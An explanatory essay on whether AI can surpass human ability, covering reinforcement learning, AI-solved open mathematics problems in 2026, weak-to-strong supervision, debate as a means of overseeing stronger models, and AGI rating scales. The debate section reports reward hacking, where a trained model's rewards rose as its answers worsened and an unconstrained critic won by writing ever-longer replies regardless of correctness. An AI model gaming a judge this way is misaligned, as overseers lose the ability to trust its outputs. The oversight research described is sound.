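Silver and Sutton argued that learning from a machine's own experience would overtake learning from people. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language so that a program can check every step. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. They wanted machines to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as a heart rate or an exam mark. They warned that a machine rewarded according to a person's opinion of its plan cannot discover a plan better than that person can appreciate.

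Developers are running short of good human text, and experience also helps with this shortage. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models acting in simulations and in the real world may overcome it relatively smoothly.

### Does such training add abilities?

A model learns only from its own successes, so it must already be able to succeed occasionally. Some researchers concluded that reinforcement learning merely makes a model do reliably what it could do before. They test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

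pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second.

| Attempts allowed | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained one can solve more problems if someone sorts through 256 answers to each.

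Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its version trained with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts per question. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, only the base model could solve four of the problems, and there were none that only the trained model could solve.

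Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, reported the opposite in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer, on about 136,000 problems of several kinds. Its success rate on a set of logic puzzles, with one attempt at each, rose by 54.8 percentage points, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed however many times it tried. On some mathematics problems that the original model already handled well, the trained model solved fewer when given many attempts, as Yue's team had found. Both results can be right if the outcome depends on how long the training lasts and how familiar the problems are.

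The measure is also unreliable when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and the trained model then kept its lead even at large k.

For long problems, there is little difference between adding an ability and bringing out one the model already has. If a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 29 billion attempts. Nobody would ever see it succeed, even though it can already do each step some of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time.

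### The mathematics of 2026

Problems that people have tried and failed to solve are a better test than any contest of whether language models are limited to human ability, because no solution exists for a model to copy. That limit seemed real in January 2026, when the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that models were at "about the level of a contest problem" (quoted in Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*).

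In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. Finding them used about $2,000 worth of tokens, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

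A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI had given about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, and published solutions to 372, or about 9 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that 127 of the solutions came with code that a computer could check, and that the company released no data on the failures. This makes it hard to tell which kinds of problem the model could not solve. OpenAI later withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and all three lacked checkable code.

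The blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that most solutions took a single prompt and about three hours of computing. The prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open", which addresses the worry that a model will predict what a person would say. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which by his account far outpaced him near the end. Three days later Anthropic released a model's proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture using the permanent, which differs from a matrix's determinant only in its signs. The determinant is easy to compute, and the proof establishes that no similarly efficient method exists for the permanent.

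djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year brought more than four. Laboratories naturally aim at famous problems, so the figure probably overstates progress on obscure ones. But people had aimed at the famous ones too, for much longer.

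djbinder found no support for some observers' view that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. Being good mainly at counterexamples would have been a serious limitation, because one can sometimes find them by trying huge numbers of cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

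Combining knowledge from many people seems to have mattered in many of the solutions. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reports that many of the October papers joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, drawing on more knowledge than one person could hold. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometrical space with an object from a different field. Sauer had used it in a paper, which a colleague later extended in a second paper. OpenAI's solutions to two problems, which Sauer says could not be further apart, used the trick and both papers in a way that no person had combined them.

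In *Slopocalypse*, a critical commentary on the October release, Peter Woit of Columbia University asks whether the model got its proofs from mathematicians' private work. Nobody outside the company can rule this out for all 372 problems. It seems very unlikely for the result OpenAI announced three weeks later, because the people most likely to have known of an earlier human proof were as surprised as anyone.

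### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

That result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem mentioned earlier. A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps, which is more than 10^30 for 100 variables. The best method people had found takes about 1.307^n steps, or roughly 420 billion for 100 variables, and their recent improvements had changed only the fourth decimal place of the base or later.

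One can also write 1.307^n as 2^(0.386n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number in front of n cannot fall below some limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under a stronger version, c approaches 1 as the clauses get longer.

Neither had a proof, but both were extremely useful. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, and a fast method for some other problem would give a fast method for 3-SAT, then the other problem must be hard too. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites an estimate by Anthropic that more than 800 papers assumed ETH. Some people doubted it, notably Ryan Williams of MIT, who says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt "vindicated" when it was refuted.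 But a model that gave the majority view of its training text would have assumed ETH was true. Pooling opinions, as with the nine judges, would have made this error more certain.

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both found refutations on 16 October. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sets out OpenAI's version in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. For clauses of any fixed length, the algorithm decides whether a formula can be satisfied, and even counts the ways of satisfying it, in a time that grows essentially as

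2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

Dividing the exponent by n gives the cost per variable, which ETH said could not fall below some fixed c. Leaving out the constant that the O conceals, it falls like this:

| Number of variables | Cost per variable |
|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.97 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

The constant in the exponent of the running time eventually falls below every positive number, which is enough to refute ETH. The stronger version of the hypothesis implies ETH, so it is false too.

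Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's method turns the counting problem into a sum over a network in which every node connects to every other. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its connections. For each way of filling in the strings, the matching numbers from all the tables are multiplied together, and the answer is the sum of these products.

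Computing the total directly is infeasible, so the algorithm rewrites part of the calculation as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation in a suitable order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number, and divides the computation per bit by √2. Together, these effects produce the √log n in the formula.

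Nobody will run this algorithm. Majdoddin estimates that for general 3-SAT, Anthropic's bound beats the best older method only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Improvements bring this down to 2^(8.6 billion), a number about 2.6 billion digits long, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. He also proves that no algorithm built on the same general plan can beat the older method below about 2^6000 variables, however well it is tuned. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class but needs formulas that are just as impractically large.

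People quickly simplified the refutation. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was easier to follow but gave weaker bounds, and Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Researchers also found consequences missing from the original papers. Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models, points out that the result also refutes a hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible when not all can hold.

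The damage to the earlier papers is smaller than one might expect from the number 800. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. The conjecture is, in effect, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because n · log log n / √log n eventually grows faster than n^c for any such c. ETH implied, for example, that finding a route through every point of a flat network takes a time whose exponent grows at least as fast as n^0.5. Under the older conjecture, the exponent still grows faster than n^0.49. Many other results survive with a similarly small loss, though the conjecture is too coarse to support those that depend on a logarithmic factor.

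*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives faster methods for several standard network problems, but is not known to do so for those whose solution must form one connected piece. The natural way to express that condition in logic uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, which is worse than trying every possibility.

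### Where nothing checks the answer

The results of 2026 refute the ceiling argument for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Unlike AlphaZero, the models started from human writing, yet they solved problems that nobody had solved, and in the case of ETH they overturned an assumption in most of that writing. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran the check of the Riemann proof on his own computer, says in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* that the proof builds on decades of human research. Every proof by a person also builds on earlier research, and nobody concludes from this that mathematicians cannot exceed their teachers.

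It remains unclear how much of the success came from pooling and how much from training on checkable answers. Pooling works wherever people have written a lot, so if it was the main cause, we should expect similar results in history or economics. If checking was essential, progress will be slower in subjects where checks are slow, expensive or impossible. Epoch AI's invention test gives some support to the second view, since the models there had to judge ideas by expensive training runs and did much worse than people.

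Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI will advance fastest in subjects that proceed by deduction. Physics is harder because physicists need experiments to choose between two consistent theories. The article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That single failure is weak evidence, since physicists have not managed it either. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, makes the general point that any intelligence is limited by its need for knowledge that it can get only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that later models will be more intelligent than people anyway. That may be so, and a more intelligent system would choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to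 wait for them, as Max More argued about very fast minds.

Mathematics also has parts that can't be checked. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows, but it doesn't confirm that the question was worth asking or was written down correctly. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs for questions that people had misstated. People also chose the 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) doubts that current models would have thought of compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans, because it began with somebody asking whether a good image needs so many measurements. That claim is hard to test, and the mathematician also thinks AI could have sped up the work once people were pursuing it.

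Where no program can mark the answer, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, or train a second model to predict what people would say. Careless mistakes by individual judges tend to cancel out, but mistakes that most judges share do not. If most readers prefer a confident economic forecast to an accurate one that admits its uncertainty, training on their choices will produce confident forecasts, and more training will make the problem worse. The model is then limited once more by human ability, this time by what people can recognise as good. That may be well above what they can produce, since many people who could never write a great novel can recognise one. The size of this gap is uncertain and probably varies a great deal between subjects.

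## The weak-to-strong experiments: supervising a system more capable than its supervisor

Developers who ask people which of two answers is better rely on those people being able to tell. An experienced programmer can judge a short program in minutes, but nobody can judge a million lines of complicated code that way. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure what happens when a judge is less capable than the system it judges, usually by using a weaker AI model in place of people.

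### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually has three steps.

1. People compare several answers that a model gave to the same request and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
3. The first model answers many new requests, and training strengthens the answers that the reward model scores highly.

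The reward model typically gives each answer a score r, and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of chess players. A one-point lead means that 73 per cent of raters should prefer A, and a two-point lead means that 88 per cent should.

The scores therefore measure what raters prefer, and training on them reinforces any mistake most raters share, as in the earlier example of confident economic forecasts.

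### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman assistant to supervise, so they had small models supervise larger ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in training as the smallest. For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this score the ceiling.

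Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

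The weak-to-strong experiments covered chess puzzles, the reward modelling that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a text is favourable.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
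| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close | better results, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | roughly 10 to 20 points more |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the results were worst on reward modelling, which RLHF depends on. On chess puzzles, larger students trained by the same supervisor also recovered less of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

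Supervising in stages improved results on chess. A small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught an even larger one. People might likewise supervise a slightly superhuman system and have it supervise a more capable one. In early trials, however, the staged method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### Why a student can do better than its teacher

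The student has already learned a great deal before it is trained on the teacher's labels. A large model trained on millions of reviews can tell praise from complaint, so the labels only need to indicate that this is the distinction people want. If the teacher mislabels sarcastic reviews more or less at random, no simple rule reproduces those mistakes, and the easiest rule for the student to learn is the correct one. If the teacher instead marks every long review as favourable, the mistake follows a simple rule, and the student may learn to make the same mistake.

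The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones. But when a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once, because it had started to learn the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited examples, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would end up no better than its teacher. The method that helped most on language tasks counteracted this by reinforcing the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the labels.

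Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified learner. Let r be the distance between the student's settings and the settings that would give correct answers. If the student starts close enough, each step of training on the weak labels pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least

μr² − φr

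μ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ is an upper limit on the bias from the teacher's mistakes. The expression is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. With μ at 2 and φ at 0.5, the student is guaranteed to improve only until it is 0.25 away from the truth. More labels from the same teacher do not change this distance, but halving the teacher's bias halves it.

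In this model, a student that starts from random settings begins too far away to learn, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of versions of real language models, saved at different points in their first stage of training on text. Students began to outperform their teachers only after enough of that training, and the change was fairly abrupt.

Other theoretical work also finds that the teacher's faults limit the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the teacher's accuracy and on whether its confidence matches how often it is right. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the true answer.

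### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues listed two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman system, and both could make their results look too good. First, a system that has learned from human writing will be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, so when it trains on people's labels it may simply learn to say what a person would say. The large models in the experiment had never practised predicting small models, so they were less likely to imitate their supervisors in this way.

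The second difference is that the students had probably already seen people do similar tasks well. Simple science questions like those in one of the tests are common on the internet. A superhuman ability, like AlphaZero's at chess, may appear in no human text and could be harder to bring out with labels. Burns and colleagues checked this by using AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to teach a stronger model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. That is reassuring, though people easily recognise objects in photographs.

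"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" adds that people may make different kinds of mistakes than weak models do, and that nobody yet knows how developers will build superhuman systems. The experiments also left out the third step of RLHF, so they measured how well a student model predicts preferences but not how an assistant behaves after training on those predictions.

The measure also depends on having correct answers, because without them there is no ceiling. On real superhuman tasks that nobody can check, people could not calculate how much of the gap they had recovered or tell when the student had started to learn their mistakes.

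### Harder tests

Later experiments found conditions in which weak supervision worked less well. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the student recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap between its supervisor's ability and its own potential as that gap widened. This matches the chess results more closely than the language results.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave the teacher work that was unfamiliar as well as difficult. The teacher learned from ordinary photographs and then had to label versions corrupted in 19 different ways. In 11 of the 19 cases, the student did worse than the teacher. The results improved considerably when the student learned from several teachers, starting with the examples on which they all agreed and gradually working out which teachers to trust. The researchers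 compare the teacher to a radiologist who misreads scans from a new type of machine. The comparison seems apt for superhuman work, which would be unfamiliar to everyone.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test on a task at which models are much better than people. People were right an estimated 60 per cent of the time. A method that used no human labels, but searched for a set of answers that were consistent with one another according to the model, reached 80 per cent. This matched training on correct answers and beat training on the human labels. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun. People may therefore still be the only source of information about what they want, even where they are poor judges of what is true.

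Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests overstate how well such methods work. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only for easy questions. When the task was to classify political statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. A second test used training examples that were nearly all of one kind, and a third mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

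The best result so far came from nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers first spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small Qwen models. The nine copies then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics but only 47 per cent on code.

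Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain several of the methods. One estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines this with the student's own first opinion. Suppose the student is 80 per cent sure that answer A is better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time on such questions, the probability that A is better is

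(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the method favours A. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.31 and the teacher's label stands. The method has no correct answers to learn from, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, and gained half a point, which could easily be chance. The model's first opinions, at least the way they asked for them, were too weak to correct the labels. The agents had also received a PGR score for each attempt on the small models, which was possible only because the correct answers were known. The 97 per cent shows how useful a weak teacher's labels can be once somebody has found the right method, but people supervising a superhuman system could not search for the method in the same way.

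### Two stronger models and a weaker judge

Another approach is to help the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a judge can recognise a mistake once an opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not, though a tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Debate helped both human and AI judges a great deal. Judges became more accurate when the debaters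 were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was.

These judges lacked information more than ability, and a debater could often settle the question by quoting the right sentence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and neither side had a hidden text. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. All the questions in the table have two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

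| Experiment | Judge | Right without help | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | people | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | – | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | – | 79.0% |

In Carro's study, the people who heard one adviser were a separate group that had started at 51.3 per cent, so the adviser did not help them. Debate did help, but 57.6 per cent is a low score for someone supervising a machine. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised the score to 65.3 per cent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though Claude's decline could be chance. Most of the other AI judges showed no improvement comparable to the people's.

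*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. The pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

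Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further argument added nothing measurable. A good criticism gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. A superhuman critic would easily find mistakes, but its criticisms may become harder to judge, because some mistakes in superhuman work may have no short demonstration that a person could check.

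Very weak judges may do better when the two advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average, but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The danger is that the advisers can agree on something false.

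Debate can also provide the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its verdicts became less reliable as training went on, and the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When a critic could respond to each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

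The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without. Training on correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without it and training on correct answers. The judge, which could solve only 66.7 per cent of the problems, had helped to train a model better than itself. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct.

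### Work that a program can check

The judges in these experiments are unreliable because they have to form an opinion. Checking a proof in a formal language such as Lean doesn't require one, because a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. The kernel is far less capable than any mathematician, but it can check a superhuman mathematician's proof, and a more persuasive author is no more likely to get a flawed proof past it.

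This is a clear exception to the rule that a supervisor must be about as capable as the worker, but it covers only work whose success people can define exactly. People can define what it means for a program to sort a list correctly and then demand a proof, but nobody knows how to write such a definition for doing what the user really wanted.

People may also learn nothing from a verified proof. The organisers of the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, faced this problem. Their *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions about their results, though one purpose of the conference is for researchers to learn from one another. The committee also feared that submissions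 might rise from about 800 to 1,600 or more, too many to discuss properly.

The new rules, which the committee calls experiments, limit each author to five papers and require every submission to be published with its authors' names. Authors, reviewers and committee members may all use AI. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human and take responsibility for the paper.

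Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas of the proof, the difficulties and why the result matters. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but the author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper solely because the talk is poor. A correct solution to a famous problem could therefore be rejected because nobody who submitted it can explain it.

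The video tests the author's understanding, and the committee judges the paper separately. Under these rules, anyone presenting a machine's proof has to learn it first. This is reasonable while people can learn such proofs in a few weeks, but it would exclude a correct proof that nobody could follow. Wen and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI research. They could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they think that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they suggest also training the agents to make their work understandable.

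## Scales for intelligence above the human range

A proof checker can confirm that a machine has proved something no mathematician could, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the machine is. That requires a scale, and most scales for AI compare machines with people, much as exams compare people with one another. These scales work while the machine is within the range of the people it is compared with, but they work less well once it surpasses the best of them.

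### Percentiles and full marks

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known scale of this kind. It rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | at least equal to an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
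| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A program's percentile depends heavily on who is in the comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A mediocre program for translating Finnish would beat almost everybody in such a sample drawn outside Finland, but could still be worse than most professional translators of Finnish.

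A general system reaches a given level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or how many a system must pass, and they propose no test. They also leave open whether the people it is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. A self-driving car should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

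Level 5, the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, has no upper limit. AlphaGo Zero easily beat AlphaGo Master, which had already beaten the best professionals, but both programs are at level 5 because both outperform everyone. The scale is even less informative about abilities that people lack. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be able to communicate with animals. A machine that understood a tenth of what whales tell one another would be at level 5, and so would one that understood nine tenths.

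*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in points rather than percentiles. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived that theory from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

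| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the tests run from arithmetic to calculus. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points. GPT-5 also had the one point available for reading speed, and reading a thousand times faster would not have earned it another. Hendrycks and colleagues set out only to test for human-level ability, so these limits are not a fault in their test, but a total of 100 would not show how far a system had gone beyond people.

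A system's scores on separate abilities are more informative than their total. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, yet they add the scores together. GPT-5's total put it more than halfway to AGI, even though its lowest score was zero. The researchers recommend publishing the whole profile because a system with a total of 90 and a zero for storing memories would resemble a brilliant person with amnesia.

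Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may keep a very long record of its work in its context window and reread it when needed. They say this takes a lot of computation and breaks down on work that takes weeks. If so, the model deserves its low mark for memory. But if a machine with good notes did the work as well as a person with a good memory, we could infer from its zero for memory that it is unlike a person, but not that it is less able.

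### The claims of September 2026

Early in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes the whole post, in which Huang also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors that trained the model and another 400,000 coming online next. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was Huang's second such declaration that year, and in the earlier one he had cited the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

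Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a similar view of Astra: "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed.

In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Even so, ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove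 that a system is AGI.

On the most generous definitions, AGI arrived several years before Huang said it had. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any subject and attempt a very wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues placed the same models at level 1, since a system that attempts everything but often gets it wrong is general but not very good. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of their paper still rates AI as "emerging", not "competent", AGI.

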